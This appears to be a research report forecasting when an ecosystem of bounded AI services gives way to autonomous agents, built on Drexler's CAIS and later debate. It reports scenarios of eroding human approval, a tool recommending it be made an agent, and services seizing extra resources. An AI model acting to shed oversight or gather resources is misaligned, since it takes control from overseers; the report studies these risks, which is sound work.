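# Forecasting when a services-based AI ecosystem gives way to autonomous agents

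## Bounded AI services and autonomous agents: where the question comes from

People can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a bounded service or as an autonomous agent. A bounded service delivers a defined result for a defined task, using limited resources and time. For example, a lawyer pastes in a contract in Portuguese and gets it back in English. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval. If the lawyer asks it to get the contract signed, it looks up the other party, writes the emails, answers objections and sends reminders until the signed contract comes back.

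In a services ecosystem, most AI work comes from many bounded services that people or firms combine and direct. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a world at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and treated general autonomous agents as optional. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such an ecosystem would last. The phrase "collapse into agents" covers several ways it might end, from customers changing what they buy to firms that stay with services losing to competitors.

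### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of every possible next token (roughly a short word or part of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from all the text before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters to make real text as probable as possible, and further training on examples and ratings makes the model follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces output, so it cannot open a file or look up today's exchange rate, and the computation stops when the answer is complete.

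Developers connect a model's text output to the world through tool calls. In the model's input, they list the functions it can request, such as searching the web or sending an email. When the model outputs a function's name and arguments in the agreed format, an ordinary program outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Only the outside program contacts the mail server, and the program's owner can set it to refuse a request or ask a person first.

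An agent is a model that makes tool calls in a loop. For example, a model might be instructed to find out why a shop's nightly sales report is wrong and fix it. The model writes a plan and requests the code that produces the report. The program running the loop returns the file. The model then requests a test run, receives an error message, and outputs a correction. The loop continues until the model outputs that the job is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps, money or time. Nobody specifies the sequence of steps in advance, unlike in a conventional program that calls a model at fixed points.

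The outer program can be quite short, and the model inside it can be the same one that translates contracts. Developers also train models specifically for long tasks, so some of the difference between a service and an agent is in the model's parameters. Much of it is outside the model, in the list of tools, the limits and the points where a person must give approval.

### What Drexler proposed

None of this existed in its present form when Drexler wrote. At the time, most work on the dangers of advanced AI assumed a single agent. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what might follow if such a machine had goals of its own. In the standard scenario, one system rewrites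 itself, becomes generally capable and then acts on the world.

Drexler, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with where AI systems come from and what people use them for. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), his slides for a January 2019 workshop, reduces the argument to a short chain of questions. AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can automate it, and doing so improves the AI in turn. He calls the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

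In Drexler's account, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. He writes that services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and much of his safety argument depends on those bounds. Bostrom had argued that an agent with a far-reaching goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever that goal is. A system whose job ends when a translation is finished has no use for either, and spending effort on them would make it slower and more expensive than a rival. The bounds apply to the job and don't limit the system's knowledge. A translation system might do better with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and it would still produce only one text.

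Task-bound tools leave a gap when a task arises for which nobody has built a tool. Drexler's solution is a service that develops new services. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he sees no need for any one system to contain them all. When a new request arrives, some services interpret it and ask for clarification, others propose and build a system, and others test, monitor and upgrade that system. The collection as a whole can then handle any task, although no single service can. In the slides, the "C" in CAIS (comprehensive) takes the place of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

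In his argument about AI research, Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let machines automate or speed up every human task, a piece at a time. These tasks include the research that people still do, so it follows that advances in AI will speed up AI research too. Research tools would then produce better research tools without any system modifying itself, and each released product could stay fixed. The examples available to Drexler were modest, mostly programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs within limits that people had set.

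Self-driving cars are his second illustration. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. Manufacturers pool the experience of N cars, so they collect a given amount in 1/N of the time. They train new software centrally, test it and then send it to the whole fleet. The classic picture of a self-improving agent combines acting and learning, which engineers in this case have practical reasons to keep separate.

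### What "no compelling value" means

Drexler's most disputed claim is that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". He was answering two arguments that such agents are inevitable. The first is that self-improving AI would turn into them almost automatically. In Drexler's account of automated research, AI can keep improving without an agent. The second is that the agents would be too useful for anyone to resist building. Drexler replies that clients pay for results, such as a car ride or a spacecraft design, and that a full set of services, including one that creates new services, would supply the same results. Combining research, planning and action in one opaque system would make it harder to build and test, and he could find no benefit that would make up for this.

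Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a general system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world, so his claim is narrower than it sounds. He expected people to want AI that plans and acts, and he counted stable, task-focused agents as services. A program that repairs the sales report overnight and then stops would therefore be a service, even though it chooses its own steps. In later arguments about whether "agents" have proved Drexler wrong, people often confuse whether a job is bounded with who chooses the steps.

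He forecast that broad services at a superintelligent level "will (or readily could)" precede agents at that level. The words in brackets weaken the forecast considerably, because "readily could" would remain true even if developers built the agents first. He also mixed forecast with advice. The slides are labelled "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the report recommends that developers keep to the services pattern because it seems safer and slows them down only a little.

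He distinguished between tactical and strategic competition. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward speed, so people will hand those decisions to machines. He saw little pressure to do the same with strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose among them by instinct. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority.

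Drexler thought AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because many people want it and advanced services would make it easier to build. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought it possible, even likely, that someone would build adaptive systems with open-ended aims such as making money. He hoped powerful services would come first, so that people could use them for advice and security before they had to deal with a hostile agent. Refuting him would take a general, self-modifying agent that either arrived before comparably capable services or did valuable work that services could not do. The popularity of agent products alone would not refute him.

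### How readers took it

Drexler's report reached many people through a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease and wants nothing. He also noted that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. The review is misleading on one point, because it describes the complete automation of AI research as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice, with human researchers still needed to put the results together. Drexler saw it as the natural end of a trend already under way, and he warned that it could make AI advance faster than people expected.

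Alexander's doubts have held up better. He imagined a planning service that learns from past attempts and gives its suggestions to a person. He thought it would get less done than an agent free to act, and that this would create pressure to build the agent. He noted that Drexler disagreed and admitted that he did not understand why. He also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services, for instance by practising in simulated worlds, and how far anyone can separate thinking from agency, since a good thinker constantly chooses what to read and whom to ask. Readers of his draft pointed him to an older essay by the writer Gwern on why tools tend to become agents. Ngo (2019) had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he wrote that he found the ideas important but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions.

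Trends in machine learning were another reason for doubt. In computer vision and language processing, single networks that learned a whole task from raw data had overtaken pipelines of separately designed parts. If the pattern held, services would still come first, as Drexler expected, because structured systems need less computing power and become available sooner. But contrary to his view of what follows, a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

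### One model underneath many services

Drexler's report came out at the start of 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2, and it barely discusses foundation models, the most important development that followed. A foundation model is one large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts cheaply to particular jobs. Many readers had understood Drexler to be describing separate systems, each trained for its own task, that would spread gradually through the economy from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

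Some invented figures illustrate why that picture failed. Suppose a separate system costs $10 million per task, while a general model costs $400 million plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For fifty tasks, the general model is only slightly cheaper, at $450 million versus $500 million. For five hundred, it costs $900 million versus $5 billion. The case for paying the large fixed cost once grows with the number of tasks, and after that automation can spread quickly across tasks that have little in common.

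Only a few firms can afford the fixed cost, so the supply of underlying models becomes concentrated. Services built on the same model also inherit its faults. Specialisation survives mainly because narrower models cost less to run, and a firm that only needs translation doesn't want to pay for a model broad enough to help manage a company.

Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023 and thought its abstract scheme had held up well, although the technology looked like nothing he had foreseen. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that could provide many of them. He thought this partly supported his scheme, because general ability makes it easier to adapt a model to a focused role. He still saw a world of AI services and knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable. But he conceded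 that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, that their development seemed likely, and that dangerous ones might prove unavoidable.

Drexler argued in 2019 that AGI agents were harder to build than services and no more useful. The concession weakens the first claim more than the second. A foundation model removes much of the difficulty because it already has broad abilities, and running it in an agent loop is one more adaptation that takes little work. This does not change whether agents are more useful than services. The first claim also still partly holds, because a model in a loop is not the self-modifying agent Drexler had in mind.

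In issue 441 of the newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) credits him with having sensed, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an independent agent. That is a fair account of what came first, but it does not settle what happens once every provider of services already owns the main component of an agent. A firm can sell a model as a translator and also run the same model with a mailbox, a budget and no supervision. A forecast has to explain what determines which of the two a firm does, and when the second becomes the normal case.

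## Five things a collapse into agents could mean

A forecast needs an event that someone can check on a given date, and "services collapsed into agents" is too vague to check. Lassiter and Bent surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model controls how it does them. Both descriptions fit a program that repairs a shop's sales report overnight as well as a program that runs the shop.

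People who predict a collapse also have different events in mind. Some expect office workers to hand whole jobs to AI systems instead of asking them questions. Others expect that nobody will check what the systems do, or that firms that keep checking will go out of business. The table separates five such changes. Both the division and the tests are original to this report.

| Shift | What changes | Counts as reached when |
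|---|---|---|
| Usage shift | Systems that carry out multi-step tasks do most AI work, in place of systems that answer single requests | Agent products generate over half of all text from the three largest model providers in a calendar quarter |
| Approval shift | Agents take most consequential actions without a person approving or watching them | A person approves or watches under a quarter of consequential agent actions in a random sample |
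| Consolidation | One general agent replaces separate specialised services as the thing customers buy | The median large firm spends over half its AI software budget on one general agent, and uses it for at least three kinds of work that specialised services also offer |
| Standing goals | Widely used systems pursue goals with no set end and choose their own next tasks | At least one in ten firms that use AI has run such a system for 90 days or more |
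| Displacement | Organisations that rely on bounded services can no longer compete with those that rely on autonomous agents | Within three years, firms that stay with bounded services lose half their combined market share in at least three large industries, while similar firms that rely on agents do not |

### The usage shift

The staff of an accounting firm might ask a model forty questions a day about tax rules. After the usage shift, they give it a client's receipts and get back a draft tax return. The model opens the files, sorts the expenses, detects a missing invoice and recalculates the total. The staff can still check every figure before filing, and the firm can still pay for a separate payroll service, so this shift can happen without any of the other four.

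The usage test needs a rule for which products count as agents. A program that calls a model at fixed points counts as a service, however long the job. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent systems, required an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions. The usage test uses the same number as a practical minimum.

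The measure is the token share, the fraction of all text generated by a provider's models that comes from its agent products. The threshold is half, the ordinary meaning of "most". Tokens are largely a convenient choice, because providers already count them for billing. The drawback is that agents produce a lot of text. Suppose 95 people each ask one question and get 500 tokens back, while five people each run an agent that generates 20,000. The agent users are 5% of the people but account for about 68% of the tokens. Counting people could put the shift years later than counting tokens, and neither count measures the value of the work.

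### The approval shift

In this shift, people supervise agents less while they work. Before it, someone usually checks a payment or an email before it goes out, or follows the work closely enough to interrupt. Afterwards, an agent's email often reaches its recipient before anyone else has seen it.

The accounting firm shows that usage can shift while approval stays, but the reverse is also possible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes card-fraud systems that approve or decline a purchase within milliseconds, under preset rules and with no person involved. If most agents were like this and everyone else kept asking chatbots questions, the approval shift would have happened without the usage shift.

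The test covers only consequential actions, because millions of harmless file reads would otherwise dominate the count. Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. A reasonable cut-off is the seventh class, communication with outsiders. The classes above it are limited transactions, moving funds, regulatory filings, changes to access or infrastructure, and delegation to other agents. Delegation should count only when the helper agent receives the power to do something else on the list, since an agent may create a helper merely to read documents faster. Hsu and colleagues point out that, on this ordering, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval.

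Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes close to the measurement required. It samples individual tool calls and uses a model to estimate whether a person was in the loop and whether the action was reversible. But it treats each call in isolation and misses any review that customers do later on their own systems, and long runs of file edits make up a large part of the sample.

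Because of those gaps, the threshold is a quarter, although "most actions without a person" strictly means that people take part in under half. If the true figure is 45% and the estimate can be wrong by ten points, the estimate could fall on either side of 50%, but it would stay above 25%. The lower threshold means that the test will detect the shift late. Reaching it would not show that the world had become more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built system with no live approval can be safer than one that depends on an inattentive supervisor.

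### Consolidation

A collapse into agents could mean consolidation, where one general agent replaces several specialised services. For example, a firm might cancel its translator, contract checker and customer-support bot because one agent does the work of all three. Consolidation changes what the firm buys, but not necessarily how much supervision the software gets, since the general agent could still ask permission before every step. Hundreds of specialised agents could also work unsupervised without a general agent replacing them.

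Concentration among model makers is a separate matter, because customers can have many products to choose from even if most of them run on a few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on just three families of models.

Budget share alone would give false positives, because a firm that had bought one general product and nothing else would pass. The test therefore also requires the agent to do at least three kinds of work for which specialised services are on sale. Deciding what counts as general is harder. Staufer and colleagues excluded tools that only write code but included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can do other jobs by writing programs for them. Vendors also sell agents together with office software at a single price, so the agent's share of the budget is partly a guess. And a firm that spends 55% on one agent and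 the rest on a dozen specialised services passes, although it is far from replacing them. An 80% threshold would be closer to complete replacement, and firms would reach it later.

### Standing goals

A collapse into agents could mean that nobody assigns an AI system its next task, though a person may still have set the goal. Translating a contract has a clear end, but a system told to keep a shop profitable has to keep working out for itself what to do each day.

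A system with standing goals could stay under close control if, for example, it proposed a new project every Monday and waited for the shop's owner to agree. Conversely, the approval shift could happen without standing goals if thousands of agents each finished one job unsupervised and then stopped.

Lassiter and Bent describe a scoring method by Chiappetta and Mahari that could help identify these systems. It grades several traits from 0 to 4. On volition, a system scores 0 if it acts only when prompted and 3 if it launches multi-step plans independently. On temporal commitment, it scores 3 if it keeps to long-term plans under mild disturbance. A system that scores at least 3 on both and is pursuing a goal with no end date would qualify. The scores measure what a system can do, so a survey would still need to establish how firms run it.

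The thresholds of one in ten firms and 90 days are rough. "Widely used" could as easily mean one in twenty firms or one in three. But one in ten is high enough to exclude hobbyists and pilot projects at a few technology companies, and 90 days is long enough to exclude most single jobs that take a long time.

### Displacement

Displacement concerns the firms that don't switch to autonomous agents. For example, one freight broker might have agents that negotiate with carriers all night and book the trucks, while another has a clerk approve every quote. The agents have displaced the second broker if it keeps losing customers and cannot win them back while it keeps the clerk.

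Displacement depends partly on the approval shift, because the winning firms must let agents act with little approval. But those firms could be a small minority of AI users, so the approval shift need not have happened across the whole economy. The other four shifts could also all happen without displacement, if agents turned out to be convenient but did not determine which firms win.

Of the five, displacement has the weakest test. Firms that adopt new technology slowly may also be badly run, and comparing firms of similar size, age and past growth removes only part of that difference. Some firms will switch to agents because they would otherwise fail. This is also displacement, but the test misses it because those firms leave the group that stayed with services. Losing half the market share, say from 40% to 20%, is a severe decline but still leaves some firms in business. Requiring three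 industries reduces the risk that one special case, such as high-speed trading, determines the result. The three-year window also delays the answer, so a check at the end of 2030 would cover firms that were relying on services at the end of 2027.

### Grading autonomy by the user's role

None of the five tests measures how capable the systems are, although many scales of AI autonomy do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

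In their example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022, and the model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work, though she can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks her which literature deserves a closer look. She can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over directly. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants her to sign off on something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

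Autonomy in this sense also differs from the power to affect things. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools and regularly asks for feedback. The first has more autonomy, although the second could do far more.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng's levels to grade the agents that organisations build for themselves, traces scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Lassiter and Bent compare several modern scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system by the range of tasks it can perform without oversight. Morris and colleagues grade it by its role, from tool to fully autonomous agent, and expect the higher levels to become available as capability grows. The OECD grades it by who makes the decision,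 from systems that only recommend to systems that act without human involvement.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, offer a purely capability-based measure. They count the steps in a task, k, and the agent's success rate at that level of complexity, SR(k). For a required success rate H,

autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. Its autonomy is 4 if the user requires an 80% success rate and 8 if the user requires only 50%. This figure helps users decide which jobs to hand over. But it is the same whether they watch every step or leave the agent unsupervised, so it cannot show that any of the five shifts has happened.

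Feng and colleagues don't keep the two ideas fully apart either. They propose evaluating an agent by letting it work alone, then gradually adding human help until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone gets level 5. Yet by their own definition, the same agent would get a much lower level if its developer made it ask permission before every action. Their evaluation measures the least help an agent needs, but a forecast of the approval shift depends on how much supervision people actually give it.

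Even the user-role scale captures only some of the five meanings. The usage shift is roughly a move from level 1 to level 2 and above. A level 4 agent does not contribute to the approval shift if its user really examines each consequential action. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a chain of agents could approve one another's payments at level 4 with no person involved, which is why the approval test specifies a person. The scale does not measure consolidation or displacement, because they are facts about markets.

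### Hard cases

Suppose a research assistant spends thirty minutes on a question about battery prices, delivers a report and stops. Like the program that repairs the sales report, it is both an autonomous agent and a bounded service. It counts only toward the usage shift, because it only read and drafted. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can fully automate a small task, such as writing a sorting routine, while only helping with the larger task around it, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms. Whether the system replaces or assists a person therefore depends on how broadly the task is defined, which doesn't have to be settled to count tool calls.

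A coding agent whose user approves every step without reading is harder to classify, because every step is formally supervised. Hsu and colleagues classify it by how the reviewers behave. Their second-highest tier is for agents that handle a whole job and ask for help when uncertain, and the tier below it is for agents that need a person to approve every material action. If the log shows that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, they put the system in the higher tier, whatever its settings. They look at the time spent on each approval, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen names the specific resource affected.

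Those signs can mislead, because a careful reviewer of an excellent agent would also approve nearly everything. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest planting proposals that are wrong but harmless and counting how many the reviewer catches. The approval test could then be adjusted by that catch rate. If logs show a person approving 60% of consequential actions, but reviewers catch only a third of the planted errors, real involvement is closer to 20%, which is below the threshold, while the raw figure is far above it. The correction is crude, because a reviewer who lets a clumsy command through may still stop a dangerous one, but it is better than counting every click as supervision.

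A user who switches off approval requests may still be supervising. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than beginners do, and also interrupt it more often. Some of them seem to watch it work instead of approving each action. Watching counts under the approval test as long as the person is following the work, but an emergency stop that nobody is near does not.

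A model that directs twenty narrow services, including a translator, a flight search and a payment system, contributes to the usage shift if it chooses which services to call. If people subscribe to the model and never hear of the services, the customer-facing market has consolidated, even though a services ecosystem survives behind it, but this is not the case if they keep paying for the services separately. For the approval shift, the model and its services need to be treated as one system. Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they carry out an action none of them could perform alone.

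A monitoring agent might check a server every five minutes, indefinitely and without supervision, and send an alert when the server is down. In Anthropic's sample, work of this type, routine health checks on computer systems, averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, as scored by a model. The monitoring agent has no standing goal in the sense used here because it never chooses a new task. It would have a standing goal if it started rewriting the server's software to prevent failures and then looked for other servers to improve.

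The last case is a firm in which every service is bounded but the whole pursues profit indefinitely. In *Book Review*, Alexander suggests that AI services might do better at objective tasks, such as maximising a corporation's profits, than at vague ones, such as making it behave responsibly. Ordinary companies already work this way, with employees doing limited jobs for an organisation that has no planned end. The definition depends on where the next job comes from. If managers read the sales forecast and decide to open a branch in Leeds, the firm is using bounded services. If one service's forecast automatically triggers another to choose the site and a third to sign the lease, the combined system has a standing goal. No single component has that goal, so an inspector who examined the services one at a time would miss it.

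### Whether "service" is too vague a word

The hard cases support an objection that the computer engineer Wei Dai raised in 2019. He argued that "service" covers everything from simple image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and that the planners and researchers overlap with the general agents that services are supposed to replace. He thought "AGI" was a clearer term because it roughly meant a system that maximises expected utility, which means it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. Dai also complained that people treated services as interchangeable, when any prediction about safety would depend on which services arrived first.

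One participant in the discussion answered that the rival definition is empty if taken literally, because any behaviour, even a pocket calculator's, maximises some utility function. That is a fair point about "AGI", but it doesn't make "service" any better defined. A forecast that the services ecosystem will last is nearly impossible to refute if its defender can call each new system a service, as can easily happen with the thirty-minute research assistant.

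Four of the five tests avoid the problem because they count tokens, human reviewers, budgets, or tasks that a system set for itself, and people can count these without deciding what a service is. But the displacement test requires someone to sort firms into those that rely on bounded services and those that rely on autonomous agents, and many firms will have both. Sorting them by whether a person approves most of their consequential AI actions is workable, but two honest researchers could still classify the same bank differently. Dai's objection is therefore a good reason to be less confident in any forecast of displacement than in forecasts of the other four.

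### Agents built out of services

Agents could plausibly become the usual way to get work done while the bounded services they call do most of the work. This outcome would be neither a pure services ecosystem nor a collapse. An agent organising a conference might call one service to translate the programme, another to find hotel rooms and a third to check the contract, then shut down when the conference is over.

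Drexler, who counted task-focused agents as services, allowed for this. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he also expected some services to specialise in coordinating others. The nesting can also be reversed. Staufer and colleagues classify 13 of their 30 systems as enterprise workflow products, which typically let a firm set a fixed process and use an agent within individual steps. For example, an insurer could fix the order in which a claim moves through its offices and let an agent decide how to investigate it at the third stage.

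The arrangement could last if each part serves its own purpose. A narrow service may be cheaper to run and easier to test, and a fixed process lets the insurer require a human signature at a set step. The arrangement would break down if the coordinating agent became good enough to do the narrow jobs itself at a similar price, or if waiting for the signature did more harm than the mistakes it prevented.

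Those who predicted services and those who predicted agents could both say such a world proved them right. It would pass the usage-shift test above and probably fail the tests for standing goals and displacement. The result for consolidation would depend on whether customers paid the coordinator or the specialists, and the result for the approval shift would depend on whether anyone read the hotel contract before the agent signed it.

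## The argument that competition turns services into agents

In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler held that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can supply. Most people who disagree with him give an economic reason. If agents get more done for less money, whoever uses them will beat whoever doesn't, and nobody's preference for services will matter much. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

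1. An agent gets more done per hour of human attention than a service whose results all wait for a person.
2. Systems that choose their own actions also learn and reason better than systems that only answer questions.
3. Buyers pay for these advantages.
4. A developer or firm that holds back loses ground.

The argument concludes that services give way to agents. This could still happen if the second premise were false, because agents could win by being cheaper to use even if they were no cleverer. But the conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Without it, agents would still spread, but firms that preferred services could keep using them.

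### More work per hour of attention

Gwern makes the best-known case that competition turns services into agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI would and should resemble Google Maps. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep the calculation and leave out the execution, which would make the system far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

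Gwern's economic objection starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer causes half the delay. However good the algorithm becomes, the system can never run more than twice as fast.

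The same limit applies in an office. Suppose a report takes 45 minutes to draft and 15 to check. An AI system that drafts it in one minute cuts the total from 60 minutes to 16. Making the system ten times faster would save less than one more minute, while dropping the check would save 15. As the AI improves, the person's check takes up nearly all of the remaining time, so removing the person gives a larger proportional speedup.

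People can also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, since the rules define success exactly and a lost game harms nobody outside it. Success is harder to define in work such as checking a contract, where the reviewer is partly judging whether the client wanted that contract at all.

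Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. In a 2019 exchange with Ngo, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions. He compared this to using Google Maps. He almost always followed its directions, but he checked that it wasn't sending him onto a closed road. He argued that such checks need not slow a company by much because the AI would do most of the thinking, and that other AI services could help with them.

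Gwern and Shah can both be right, because how much a delay matters depends on how long the rest of the job takes. A board that spends two days approving a factory adds about 0.3% to a two-year project, but a two-second approval step would ruin a trade that depends on microseconds. Shah accepted that people would stop taking part in quick tactical decisions, as Drexler also expected.

Ngo replied that a person who merely confirms that a plan makes sense isn't usefully in the loop, because the AI would be acting on its own while the human stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to today's chief executives and the humans to today's boards of directors. Shah answered that people have considerable control over chief executives, at least compared with a superintelligent system that pursues a goal of its own. This disagreement matters less for a forecast than it seems to. A board approves a handful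 of decisions a year, while the company sends thousands of emails and payments. If people kept Shah's kind of strategic control and left the rest to agents, the approval shift would have happened.

There may be pressure towards agents even without a rival firm. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a tool that can only recommend plans. Someone gives it a goal and asks for the best plan that uses the available resources. Those include the AI itself, which may be more capable than any of the others. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is then some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". In the comments, one reader objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop restricts what the tool does next but not what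 the plan contains.

A mild version of this scenario is ordinary. A firm asks a model how to process invoices more cheaply, and the model suggests doing the processing itself. Another reader asked how anyone would prevent people from adding autonomy gradually when each addition seems like a good idea. In both versions, a person still makes the decision and will want to know whether the plan saves money.

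### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's other claim, which he considers more important, is about intelligence. His short proof is that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to answer, so it does as well as a tool where acting doesn't help and better where it does. He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. That condition is demanding in practice, since agents do take needless actions, and a firm that wants only a translation gains nothing from a system that might also email the client.

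His examples are stronger than the proof. Many advances in machine learning came from letting a system choose something that its designers used to fix. Attention mechanisms let a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and other methods let it choose how long to compute before answering. In active learning, the system picks which examples it wants people to label. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe". Locating that point to within ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε if the examples are chosen at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the system always asks about the middle of the remaining range. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand labels compared with ten.

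DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo shows the effect on a harder problem. It reached professional level by predicting the moves of human players, then superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern also cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained to account for how each recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The lead developer called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

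Most of these choices have no direct effect on the outside world. A network with attention can still be a translation service, and a program that searches for better network designs runs on the developer's computers. One reader of the essay, who had worked in high-frequency trading, noted that there is a lot of room between a system that can pick its training examples and one that is fully autonomous. YouTube didn't remove a human check, since nobody had been approving each recommendation beforehand. The evidence supports letting systems act while they learn, but whether the finished product should act without supervision is a separate question. Drexler's car makers handle the two differently, training centrally and then shipping fixed software.

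The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that most of the intelligence comes from acting. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares a language model to heavy lifting equipment that someone else steers. In later comments on Gwern's essay, he illustrated the comparison with the example of a trading agent built on GPT-4. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power goes into training a large static model to predict the next token. Fine-tuning, human feedback and prompts then add a light adapter that turns the predictor into a trader. He argued that developers could not train such a model mainly through action, because training takes trillions of small adjustments and rewards from the world arrive far too slowly.

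Barak's percentage describes the models of early 2023, before developers made large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) standard. His broader point holds up better, since the training that makes a model good at long tasks still starts from a predictor. If he is right, a firm that sells bounded services can use the same underlying intelligence as a firm that sells agents, so it need not fall behind in quality.

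He accepted that agents are useful, that people will build them and that humans need not always be in the loop. He thought tools and agents specialise more than they compete, and he did not conclude that services would win. But a light adapter is also cheap, so if he is right, any provider can easily turn its service into an agent. The case for a collapse then depends mostly on cost and very little on agents being smarter.

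### Whether large tasks come apart

Ngo had a different reason to expect services to fall behind, and he framed his objection to Drexler as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. A service that can plan a company's entire expansion has enough knowledge to do serious damage. Fifty services too narrow to do damage need a coordinator that understands the whole project.

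His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write them up. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so he thought it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system.

Developers did build the faculties once, in foundation models, but the result was less unified than Ngo's argument implied. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits Drexler with correctly predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit.

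The harder case was an overseer that could combine other services for any task. Ngo expected that it would need superhuman planning skills and would have to run for as long as its plan did, which would make it hard to tell from an agent. Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as Drexler's translator does, and that the overseer could consist of bounded services. Ngo then asked whether a service with a limited goal would seize extra resources if doing so helped. Shah said it would, but he hoped that a short enough time limit would prevent it from gathering and using very much.

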